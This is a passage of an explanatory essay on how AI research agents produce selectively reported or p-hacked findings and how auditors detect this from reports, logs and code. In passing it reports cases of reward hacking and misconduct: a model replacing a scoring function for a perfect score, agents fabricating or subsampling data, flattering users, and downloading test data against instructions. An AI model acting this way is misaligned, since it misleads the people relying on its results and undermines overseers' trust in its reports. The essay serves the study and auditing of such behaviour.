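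Approval from users can have a similar effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other signals that had limited flattery. Allen and Peterson suggest that training on human ratings could affect data analysis in the same way if raters sometimes prefer the conclusion they expected.

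An agent at work receives none of these rewards. When o3 replaced METR's scoring function, it gained nothing from the perfect score. An agent's "incentive" is therefore a metaphor for a habit that past rewards produced. Sometimes an agent does act much as if it had an incentive, because it can work out how a task will be scored and plan around that. Even when nothing depends on the result, an auditor cannot conclude that an agent has no reason to cheat.

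### The selection step and the wording of the request

Luo and colleagues tested two systems with a selection step that prefers high test scores. Such a step can cause selective reporting without any incentive, even if the agent behaved well in every run. As in the simulated laboratories, but on a smaller scale, a lucky run is kept and the paper omits the discarded ones.

The wording of the request affects the agent more directly. Agents asked for a compelling finding usually supplied one even when there was no effect. The closest human parallel may be the student who accepted the buffet data. But a student can hope for a publication or a reference, while an agent has nothing to gain, so its tendency to please again comes from training rather than self-interest.

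*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines whether this tendency depends on how much the user leaves open. The researchers asked agents how an exposure affected the incidence of a disease. The original prompt did not make clear whether to control for follow-up visits and medication, which come after the exposure. Controlling for such variables can hide part of the harm, because some of the effect may operate through them. In one variant, the researchers asked for the total causal effect, and in another they also pointed out that visits and medication came after the exposure. They concluded from tests with one model, GLM-5.2, that framing may matter less when the user signals the right analysis. This is encouraging for users who can give that signal, but many people use an agent because they don't know the right analysis themselves.

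### The operator who reruns the agent

The operator, the person who gives the agent its task, has incentives in the literal sense. Operators want the publication or policy brief, and they can rerun the agent if they dislike the result.

An operator who repeats a run often has different reports to choose from, since the repeated think-tank runs did not all lead with the same analysis. Agents' caution also varies between runs. Gunsilius and colleagues compared 49 simulated datasets with a moderate real effect on which GPT-6.1-Sol had reported the same analysis. The model corrected the p-value for 18 tests in 40 cases and made no correction in the other 9. In three of those 9, it kept findings with p-values in a range where the correction had removed findings from other runs. An operator who gets a cautious report might therefore get a bolder one by running the agent again.

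An operator whose agent declines a request can also switch to another model, whereas Wansink had to find a student who would take on the data after a colleague declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always declined to lead with the most compelling finding in the minimum-wage data, while the two GPT models almost never declined.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people rerun agents to get a better result. This would be hard to detect in published reports because the log of the chosen run would contain no record of the others.

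### Whether human judgment is a check

A conscientious operator might catch an agent's questionable choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested how independently experts judge an agent's advice. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference used Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to evaluate a fictional advisory programme for farms and had to recommend whether to expand it.

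The analysts made four choices, each between two reasonable methods, such as calculating the results for all farms or only for enrolled ones. According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would argue for. They forbade the agent to mislead the analyst and told it to drop its assigned option if the evidence contradicted it.

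A coin decided which option the agent favoured, so analysts would have chosen that option 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. They chose it 86% of the time, which means they chose a typical option about 72 percentage points more often when the agent supported it than when the agent opposed it. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

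In their written explanations, 77% of the analysts used at least one argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited the agent. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. An auditor who interviews such an analyst may therefore hear a sincere and sensible reason for a choice that a coin toss had largely determined.

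The effect on conclusions was less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts supported this, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. With about 25 people on each side, the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and each choice was between two acceptable methods, so deferring to the agent did little harm. The experiment does not show that experts would accept a bad method as readily. Only three of the 50 analysts made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without AI, but those 11 had chosen to do so and were less experienced on average.

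### Developers who choose models by benchmark

Developers have literal incentives too, since a higher benchmark score helps sell a model. Allen and Peterson warn that the usual benchmarks measure whether a model answers correctly, but rarely whether its answer changes when a user hints at a preferred one. A developer who chooses between versions by score alone could favour one that is easier to steer or one that games the benchmark. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a model's score can depend on whether cheating counts as success.

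This process resembles the one in the simulated laboratories, because later models inherit methods and training data from the versions that scored well. But there is only weak evidence that it makes agents worse. Developers also test for cheating and flattery, and the newer models that Gunsilius and colleagues tried resisted political personas better than the older one.

### Editors and cheap tests

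Economists usually support a finding with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with different controls, samples or models. These checks persuade readers partly because they take work to produce. In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres ask what happens when they take much less. The blogger dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, summarises their estimate that agents cut the work needed for a check by a factor of about 172, based on 14 minutes for an automated reproduction and 40 hours for the fastest comparable human one.

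Sekeres gives a simpler version of the argument in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. A researcher runs n tests and shows the editor k favourable ones, and the editor cannot see the rest. Each test is favourable with probability α if the hypothesis is false and β if it is true. The editor should consider how likely the researcher was to find k favourable tests in each case. The table applies this to independent tests with α = 5%, β = 50%, k = 3 and a 10% prior probability that the hypothesis is true.

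| Tests the researcher ran | Chance that a false hypothesis qualifies | Chance that a true hypothesis qualifies | Probability that a qualifying hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 12.5% | 99% |
| 20 | 7.5% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 100 | 88% | almost 100% | 11% |

The editor sees the same three checks in every row. After 100 tests, those checks are almost no evidence for a hypothesis, because that many tests of nearly any hypothesis would have produced them.

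An editor could ask for more checks, but the number would have to grow with the researcher's capacity to search. According to dyb, Fishman and Sekeres calculate that a journal that now sees 50 favourable checks would need about 7,000 to keep false findings at 5% of accepted findings. They use the figure, which rests on a single comparison of costs, to illustrate why counting checks no longer works. A stricter significance threshold would help less, because researchers could search for longer.

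Sekeres proposes that the editor pick the tests at random from a list fixed before anyone saw the results. Three favourable tests would then raise the probability in the example to 99% again, however many tests the researcher had run. But if the researcher can write the list or choose the hypothesis after exploring the data, the selection still happens, just at an earlier stage.

### Whether agents only imitate people

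One could object that agents face no distinctive pressures. They learned from human text, including many p-hacked papers, and may simply reproduce what they read. If so, auditors could use the methods that work on people.

Gunsilius and colleagues found that the p-values agents reported in the minimum-wage experiment bunched just below 0.05. The agents were asked for the most compelling result, but a p-value of 0.049 is not much more compelling than one of 0.051. The threshold is a human convention that the agents must have learned.

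In other respects the agents do not closely resemble human analysts. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared models by Claude Code, Codex and human teams on the immigration question, using 174 analytic decisions. None of the roughly 857,000 pairs of an agent's model and a human team's model matched on all 174 decisions. This is weak evidence of a difference, since two human teams would rarely match on all of them either. It is stronger evidence that the two agents, built by different companies, resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. The agents could still be imitating published papers in general rather than these particular teams.

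Changes during training are better evidence against pure imitation. The OpenAI model began to exit programs early because this earned a reward, while the human text it learned from stayed the same. Models from different developers also respond very differently to the same request for a compelling finding, although they presumably learned from much of the same public text. Imitation probably supplies many of the tricks and conventions, and later training affects which ones an agent uses. Tests designed for human p-hacking should therefore catch some of what agents do, but they weren't designed to detect a program that reads the answer from memory.

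### Consequences for detection

An auditor can infer less from reputation about an agent's work than about a person's. A careful economist's record is some evidence of the quality of her next paper, but if an agent did the analysis, the reader also needs to know which model, harness and prompt she used. A model's record may not apply to its next version. Sanctions still deter the people who publish the results if they expect someone to check, but they do not deter the agent during a run. Training the agent not to cheat may teach it to hide the signs of cheating.

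Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. If n estimates have equal variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent estimates. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8. An agent reviewing another's work may likewise miss an error because it would have made the same one. Mediafax reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues fear human analysts could become correlated too if they take their preferences from the same model.

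Low costs help auditors as well as people searching for a favorable result. The agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* assessed the robustness of ten published papers for $28 to $96 each, with a median working time of 3.2 hours. A journal could afford that for every empirical paper it seriously considers, though people would still have to check the agents' objections.

Complete logs and resets also give auditors evidence they could not get from a human analyst. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a logged search with a test on data held back until the search ends. But auditors cannot learn from logs or resets what the operator did between runs. The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues assumes the operator wrote the prompt without regard to the data and did not revise it after seeing results. If the operator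 tried five prompts and kept the fifth, an auditor who has only the fifth will measure the agent's selection but not the operator's.

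## What can be detected from the finished report

Readers of scientific papers rarely see the work behind them, so researchers have developed methods for detecting errors and selective reporting from the text alone. These methods were all designed for papers written by humans. Some check whether the numbers in one paper are consistent with each other, while others look for suspicious patterns in the p-values of many papers.

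### Whether the numbers fit together

Statcheck is a program that checks p-values by recalculating them from the test type, test statistic and degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size), which psychology papers usually report. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, gives the example of a t-test with 30 degrees of freedom, t = 1.96 and p = 0.059. The unrounded t could be anywhere between 1.955 and 1.965, so the p-value must be between 0.0587 and 0.0600, and the reported figure passes. If the paper had reported p = 0.049, statcheck would have flagged a serious error, because the correct value is not significant. Pleunes cites earlier studies that found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of psychology papers, and an error that changed whether a result was significant in about one paper in seven.

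The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the given sample size. If 25 people rate something from 1 to 7, the sum of their ratings is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A mean of 3.47 is therefore impossible, since the nearest possible values are 3.44 and 3.48. With 25 people, an invented mean with two decimals has a one in four chance of passing. With 100 or more, every such mean is possible, so GRIM can't help with the large surveys that agents often analyse. The same reasoning does work for scores on small test sets. A model can't be 91.5% accurate on 150 cases, because 137 correct answers give 91.3% and 138 give 92.0%.

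Statcheck assumes that the printed p-value follows directly from the printed test statistic. It may therefore wrongly flag an agent that corrects a p-value for multiple testing but prints the original statistic beside it. It may also wrongly flag an agent that estimates its p-value by resampling the data, as in one of Miao and colleagues' example specifications. Statcheck reads only results in exact American Psychological Association format, and an earlier evaluation found that it detected 61% of results. Pleunes used a language model to find the results instead, which raised detection to 98% in articles where all the results were in the web version. GRIM was harder to automate because the mean, the sample size and the type of data often appear in different parts of a paper.

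These checks can catch a number that an agent made up to fill a gap or copied wrongly from its output, but not selective reporting, because a selected result is usually calculated correctly. In the think-tank run, the p-value of 0.0123 came from a regression that the agent really ran, and it would have been just as consistent if the agent had run sixty regressions instead of six. Results from a script that uses the wrong sample will also pass, because the script calculates both the statistic and its p-value from that sample. If an agent invents a dataset and calculates every result from it, those numbers will agree too.

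### Results just below 0.05

P-hacking can leave traces in a collection of results even when every number is correct. Suppose an analyst gets p = 0.06, removes two unusual participants, gets 0.048 and stops. If many analysts do this, there will be more p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 than between 0.03 and 0.04. Planned tests should not produce this pattern, because p-values are spread evenly when there is no effect, and small ones are more common when there is an effect.

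Agents left the same trace in the minimum-wage experiment, so a bunching test would have detected that something was wrong there.

Whether p-values bunch just below 0.05 depends on how the analyst searches. Small changes to one analysis usually change the p-value only slightly, so the first significant value tends to fall just below that threshold. If an agent tests one unrelated outcome after another and stops at the first significant one, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere below 0.05. In *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking* (2016), Bishop and Thompson simulated researchers who measured several outcomes and reported only the significant ones. They found no bunching when the outcomes were uncorrelated.

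An agent that tries everything and reports the smallest p-value will have even fewer results near 0.05. *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology* lists this among the practices that produce no bunching there. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) also concludes that the amount of bunching depends on the method of p-hacking. The efficient p-hackers it describes abandon a failed study rather than adding participants, which leaves many unreported studies but little bunching. An auditor who finds no bunching therefore can't rule out selection.

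### Too many significant results

Another approach is to count the significant results. If ten independent studies each have a 50% chance of detecting an effect, all ten will be significant about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). An article that reports ten successes from ten such studies has probably left some failures out. Auditors rarely know the true chance of success, so they usually estimate it from the reported effects. Selective reporting inflates those effects, so the estimate tends to be too high and the test misses some cases.

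Researchers disagree about whether to use these tests on a single article. Replication Index describes a dispute in which Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl, whose article had come under suspicion, cited earlier warnings by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn. The tests can raise false alarms when critics apply them opportunistically or when the studies address different hypotheses. Auditors also face the multiple-testing problem, because a critic who searches a thousand honest articles for a one-in-a-thousand pattern should expect to find one.

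Ten significant results in an agent's paper are often ten versions of one analysis on one dataset. If the first version is significant, most of the others probably will be too. A calculation that treats them as independent studies would then make an ordinary set of robustness checks look suspicious.

### The p-curve

The p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in *P-Curve* in 2014, is the distribution of the significant p-values from a set of studies. It leaves out non-significant results because many are never published. When there is no effect and no p-hacking, half of the significant p-values should fall below 0.025. A real effect makes low values more common, which gives a right-skewed curve. P-hacking in small steps makes values near 0.05 more common.

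The current version of the test divides each p-value by 0.05 and converts the result to a z-score. It then adds the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of studies. For five studies with p = 0.01, each p-value becomes 0.2, which corresponds to a z-score of −0.84. The z-scores add up to −4.2, and dividing by √5 gives −1.88, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.03. This result would count as "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting alone is unlikely to explain the studies.

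That conclusion assumes that selective reporting does not itself produce very low p-values, but an exhaustive search does. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist and reports the smallest p-value. As in the earlier arithmetic, the chance that this value is below 0.05 is 64.2%. The same calculation for 0.025 gives 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 39.7%. Of the agent's significant results, therefore,

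39.7% ÷ 64.2% ≈ 62%

fall below 0.025, compared with 50% when there is no effect and no search. Among 100 such results, we would expect 62 below 0.025, and a set of 100 unselected tests would reach that number only about 1% of the time. An auditor would take the set as evidence of a real effect.

The table shows how this grows with the number of tests. The last row gives a real effect for comparison.

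| What the agent did | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results below 0.025 | Share of results below 0.025 that are also below 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no effect | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Smallest of 6, no effect | 26% | 53% | 52% |
| Smallest of 20, no effect | 64% | 62% | 56% |
| Smallest of 100, no effect | 99% | 93% | 78% |
| One test, real effect that it detects a third of the time | 33% | 71% | 70% |

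With 100 tests of nothing, the results look more convincing than those of small but honest studies of a real effect.

### Why its authors considered this rare

*p-Hacking by Post Hoc Selection With Multiple Opportunities* (2015), Ulrich and Miller's comment on the original p-curve paper, argued that the method fails to detect researchers who run several tests and report only the smallest p-value. In their reply, *Better P-curves* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson called this "a very uncommon problem".

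*Ambitious P-Hacking and P-Curve 4.0* (2016) accepts that some researchers might continue past 0.05 to get a more impressive p-value. In its simulations, reaching 0.01 took nine times as many analyses as reaching 0.05. With independent tests it would take only five times as many, because one test in 20 gives a p-value below 0.05 by chance and one in 100 gives a p-value below 0.01. The difference is probably because variants of one analysis tend to give similar answers. The simulated researchers also had only 96 analyses to choose from, so they often ran out before they succeeded.

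To guard against such researchers, they added a second test, the half p-curve, which uses only p-values below 0.025. A set of studies now passes if the half p-curve is significantly right-skewed at the 5% level, or if both the full and half p-curves are at the 10% level. This helps against a researcher who stops just after passing 0.05. It also offers some protection against an agent that reports the best of 20 tests. Of 100 significant results from such an agent, about 62 would be below 0.025, and about 35 of those would be below 0.0125. A flat curve would have 31 there, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The protection fails when the agent reports the best of 100 tests, because the half p-curve is then strongly right-skewed too.

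The reply was reasonable for people, who have to think of each analysis and run it, but the limit of 96 analyses is no longer realistic for agents. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, 60 agents working on the immigration question produced more than 6,000 specifications for about $100. These were far from independent, so the table overstates what 100 related models would do to the p-curve. The bunching in the minimum-wage experiment also shows that agents don't always choose the smallest p-value. Agents can therefore produce p-curves that look like either human p-hacking or a real discovery.

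*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) advises against using the p-curve's tests at all. It shows, for example, that a set of studies can look weaker after one of them gets a stronger result. It also reports that 84.4% of the p-curve analyses it reviewed claimed evidential value, which could mean that the test is too easy to pass or that most of the effects were real. *P-curve works in practice* (Simonsohn, 2025) agrees that the flaws exist but argues that they seldom matter. When every p-value in simulated sets was made slightly stronger, the p-curve got weaker in at most 2.8% of the sets. An exhaustive search is a more serious problem when auditing agents, because it doesn't require an unusual combination of p-values.

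Even when the p-curve works as intended, it cannot show that a particular paper is free of p-hacking. A set of studies can contain both real effects and p-hacked results, and BITSS's *P-Curve* notes that the method usually fails to detect mild p-hacking when there is also a real effect.

### One agent's many reports

A single p-value is very weak evidence of how the agent found it. In the example with 20 tests, a significant p-value is below 0.025 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for a single test, so one such result barely changes the odds that the agent searched. An auditor needs hundreds of results to measure the difference reliably.

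Human research rarely provides a suitable set of reports, because the studies come from different people and the failures often go unpublished. If an organisation runs an agent with the same model and instructions on several hundred datasets, the reports all come from what is in effect one analyst. They form a complete record only if the operator keeps every report, including those from any reruns.

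For such a record, counting significant results may be more useful than drawing a p-curve. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant finding in 97 of 99 simulated trials in which the programme had no effect. An auditor who didn't know there was no effect would still have good reason to be suspicious. Even if every trial had contained a real effect that a planned test would detect 80% of the time, the chance of 97 or more significant results would be less than one in ten million.

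The auditor would learn from the count that this agent nearly always reports a significant result, so such a result is weak evidence on its own. The auditor could not use the count to identify which findings were false, since the same agent also reported a significant result in all 99 trials where the programme did work. The p-curve might not help either, because real effects and exhaustive searches both produce low p-values.

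### What reviewers made of the opposing reports

A good reviewer can notice problems that no formula would detect, such as an unsuitable control variable. Miao and colleagues tested whether review would stop the reports in which agents with opposite beliefs had reached opposite conclusions. An AI agent first checked all 160 analyses and repaired the statistical inference where necessary. Another agent, running on GPT-5.4, then judged whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and three repeats gave nearly the same rate. The reviewing agent did not significantly favor either side's reports on any of the four questions.

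People with PhD-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses, ten per question and split evenly between the opposing beliefs. Three reviewers judged each analysis without knowing that an AI had written it or what the AI had been told to believe. A majority of reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%), and the average reviewer passed 69%.

These pass rates don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. Miao and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Pairs of human reviewers averaged 0.30, which at a pass rate of 69% means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree 57% of the time, and a panel of three such people would pass 77% by majority vote, almost exactly the observed rate. The verdict therefore seems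 to have depended more on who reviewed the analysis than on the analysis itself.

The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (AC1 = 0.52), but random verdicts at the same pass rates would have matched the majority on about 25. That estimate assumes the AI passed 29 of the 40, as the published figures imply.

Review appears not to have favoured either side, so a journal that relied on it could have published either conclusion. The high pass rates don't show that the analyses were sound, since reviewers who agreed so little can't all have been judging well. The reviewers also had little chance of noticing selection. They read structured summaries of the outcome, sample, controls and model, and the two summaries printed in the paper contain no estimate or p-value. Under their instructions, choosing a different defensible method was "not a mistake", so they were judging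 whether a competent researcher could have chosen the analysis. An agent that has run a hundred models can usually find one that meets that standard.

### AI reviewers and invented papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave AI reviewers the seemingly easier task of rejecting papers whose experiments had never taken place. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results, using one of five strategies or all five together. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper from its content alone, without running any code.

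The researchers set thresholds for acceptance by having the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They chose a strict threshold so that the share of papers above it would be as close as possible to the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. Papers above a second, looser threshold had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by people.

| Strategy for the invented paper | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
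|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose flattering comparisons and leave out uncertainty | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add precise, invented statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even the least successful strategy had about the same acceptance rate as real submissions. The most successful strategy was to claim extraordinary improvements, which should have made the reviewers more suspicious. Outsiders did become suspicious of Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups, but they could run the code.

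Reviewers sometimes raised a concern and recommended acceptance anyway. Depending on the strategy, o3 gave a passing score to 26% to 52% of the papers it had flagged. The rate for o4-mini reached 100%, but that figure covers only a handful of flagged papers.

Jiang and colleagues asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in 50 invented papers and 50 real submissions, with mixed results. With this instruction, the share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The paper does not give separate acceptance rates for invented and real papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real submissions. o3 was the best detector, catching 82% of the invented papers but also flagging 45% of the real ones. If one submission in twenty were invented, only about 9% of the papers o3 flagged would be invented.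 The other two models caught none of the invented papers with this instruction.

These results concern complete fabrication. Selective reporting should be harder to recognise because the experiments were actually run. The three reviewers were models from 2025, and newer models may well read more critically. But no reviewer can see what the code did from the text alone.

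## What can be detected from execution logs and code

An auditor can use the execution log and the code to compare a report with the work behind it. The think-tank brief led with one estimate, but the run's log contained six regressions and the agent's reason for choosing among them.

### A log audit, step by step

The auditor starts by counting the runs. This requires reading the scripts as well as the commands, because a single command can start a script that fits 200 models in a loop and prints only the best. The auditor also has to find the logs of any other agents that the main agent started. The relevant count is the number of results that could have influenced the agent's choice, which excludes a script that crashed before producing anything but includes a model that the agent fitted and later deleted.

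The auditor next traces each number in the report to the output it came from, and then to the script and data file that produced that output. Agents often edit scripts after running them, so the auditor needs the version that was actually run. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* provides a 2026 checklist for this work, which includes comparing reported values with the raw result files and parameters in the text with those in the code. Rerunning the script then shows whether it produces the reported number.

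The auditor also lists each analysis the agent tried but left out, and its result, because the number of omissions alone isn't enough to judge how misleading they are. In the think-tank run, the other five estimates were also negative, so leaving them out would mislead readers less than if three had been positive.

Finally, the auditor compares the metric, dataset and sample named in the report with those in the code. This step would have exposed the perfect scores that The AI Scientist v2 obtained on data it had subsampled or made up.

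Ordinary software can do part of the work of matching a report to its source files. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a system in which the report cites a source file and passage for every number, and a program checks that the passage contains the number. Dong took 74 correct results from small scientific programs and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log disagreed somewhere, and the program flagged all 49 without flagging any of the originals. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three files, and the program flagged none of them because it could check only that the files agreed.

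### What the log must hold, and who should write it

Those 25 cases show why the agent should not be able to edit its own log. If it can, agreement between the log and the report proves little. An agent might spoil the record without intending to deceive, by deleting failed attempts while tidying its working folder. Deliberate changes are also possible, since o3 replaced a scoring function when it had access to one.

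The harness should write the log during the run, in a place the agent cannot access. For every script and data file, it can also store a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. The auditor can later use the hashes to confirm which versions the agent used.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log's contents into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, the available tools and any standing instructions from the developer. The execution covers everything the model wrote, each command, and each result or error message. The outputs are the final submission and, on a benchmark, the grading criteria and decision. An auditor needs the full instructions to judge whether an agent gamed a score, because one task may permit a shortcut that another forbids. For a research project, the log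 should also include random seeds and any abandoned sessions.

### How much logs and code helped an AI auditor

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting the four faults they had studied in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects from these systems, half with the fault and half without. Some faults were too rare in the systems' output, so they planted them by hand. To create a data leak, for instance, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the log to match.

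The auditor was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025. It judged the projects from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together. In both cases the prompt described the fault and gave rules for spotting it.

| Fault | Detected, paper alone | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
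| Training on test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting runs by test score | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it found twice as many cases of selection by test score, with almost no change in false alarms. Detection improved most for training on test data, perhaps because the planted error was an obvious mistake in the code, so a real leak could be harder to detect.

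The paper reports p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements, but with 200 projects per setting, only the improvement for training on test data can be that significant. The other three p-values should be between about 0.000003 and 0.01 after correction for four tests, which is still good evidence that the logs and code helped. The auditor received both at once, so the experiment cannot show which helped more.

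The result for selection by test score is the most relevant to selective reporting and the hardest to interpret. One of the auditor's rules was to look for test scores far above the training and validation scores. That would help little in the ordinary case, where the selected run scored well by luck and its test score may be only a point or two too high. The prompt printed in the paper also ends with a question about whether the project involves "data leakage", apparently copied from the prompt for another fault. If the auditor received this version, the 67% may not be a fair measure of its ability.

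### What a flag means when faults are rare

Half of the projects in this test had the fault, which made a flag more reliable than it would be if faults were rarer. Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 reports and 100 of them have a particular fault. An auditor with a 78% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate will flag 78 of the faulty reports and 270 of the 900 sound ones. The share of flagged reports that are faulty is

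78 ÷ (78 + 270) ≈ 22%.

Nearly four out of five flags are therefore wrong. The audit is still useful for deciding which reports to check first, because only 22 of the 652 unflagged reports, about 3%, have the fault. With the rates for the paper alone, 10.5% of flagged reports would be faulty, so a flag would give the journal almost no new information.

At this detection rate, most flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate were below about 8.7%. Checking for several faults makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor's mistakes on the four faults were independent, 77% of reports with no faults would get at least one flag. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would reject mostly sound work, so someone has to check the evidence behind each flag.

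### Auditors tested in 2026

Newer auditors do better, although nobody seems to have run them on Luo and colleagues' projects. For *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), 17 AI researchers labeled the integrity violations in 60 agent runs averaging 797 steps. The paper's auditor uses two models from different companies. The first reads the log segment by segment and proposes violations, and the second checks each proposal against the log and then searches for any the first missed.

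This auditor found 83% of the labelled violations, and 87% of its findings were correct. Without the final search for omissions, it would have found only 39%, so even a systematic first reading of a long log missed most of the violations.

When Siow and colleagues ran the auditor on 300 more runs, it reported violations in 299 of them, with an average of 13 per run. The researchers had deliberately made some violations possible, for example by leaving test files where the agents could open them and telling the agents not to use them. More than half of the findings concerned misleading reporting or inflated claims about contributions. If 87% of these findings were also correct, an average run would still have between one and two false ones. Because almost every run had at least one reported violation, that result alone can't separate good runs from bad, and a reader needs to know which findings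 would change the conclusion.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, examined whether the organisation of a log affects what an auditor finds. They took 50 claims from each of three agent systems that had built classifiers for variable stars, and altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better. They scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of altered claims found (recall) with the share of flags that were right (precision):

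F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 when it had the logs of DiscoveryAgent, the researchers' own system, which stores each query with its report and a copy of the code. Without logs, it scored between 0.135 and 0.315 on the three systems. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so the model must have missed most of the altered claims when it had no logs.

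Auditors did worse on the other two systems' logs, where the evidence existed but was hard to find. In one case, the researchers had changed the reported rate at which a classifier confused two rare classes from 43% to 34%. Only five of nine auditors noticed, because the correct figure was in a notebook's output and not in the main results table. In another case, the researchers had deleted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this deletion, which left no wrong number to check.

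Queen and colleagues built the system that came out best, so an independent test would be useful. Their comparison of human reviewers was also very small. Four people with a paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors in an hour, while four who also had the full records and an audit agent found 3.5. The audit agent also helped to uncover a real fault by tracing some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions about protein mutations to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions. The researchers then restored the last checkpoint before the download and continued with stricter controls.

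A model can also find errors that matching software misses. In Dong's test, a model auditor flagged 23 of the 25 results that were wrong in every file, usually by working out the answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean results. Eight of those flags were correct because Dong had accidentally introduced real defects when building the test, so only four were false alarms.

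These were small programs, and the same auditor did poorly when comparing many rows of data. In tables of 120 rows, it found none of the 20 cases in which Dong had shuffled a column and none of the 20 with duplicated rows. Its results also depended on the wording of the task. When Dong described the job as one step of a problem rather than the whole problem, the share of correct scientific code it flagged fell from 69% to 36%, but its detection rate also fell, from 88% to 73%. Published error rates may therefore not apply to an auditor with a different prompt.

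### Log analysis on agent benchmarks

People who run benchmarks already use automated tools to search agents' logs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes two general-purpose ones, Docent and Inspect Scout, which use language models to look for chosen kinds of behaviour. Some benchmarks have their own checks. PaperBench searches agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and the AI judge in PostTrainBench raised 23 flags for misuse of test data across five agents.

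A problem found in the logs may be the fault of the benchmark rather than the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an official agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test questions among the examples in its prompt. The researchers discovered this through log analysis only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

Kirgis and colleagues used Docent on the 50 airline tasks in the same benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. After they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The errors were real, but the team had developed its criteria by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed, so the search was better suited to finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

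### Runs that never reach the log

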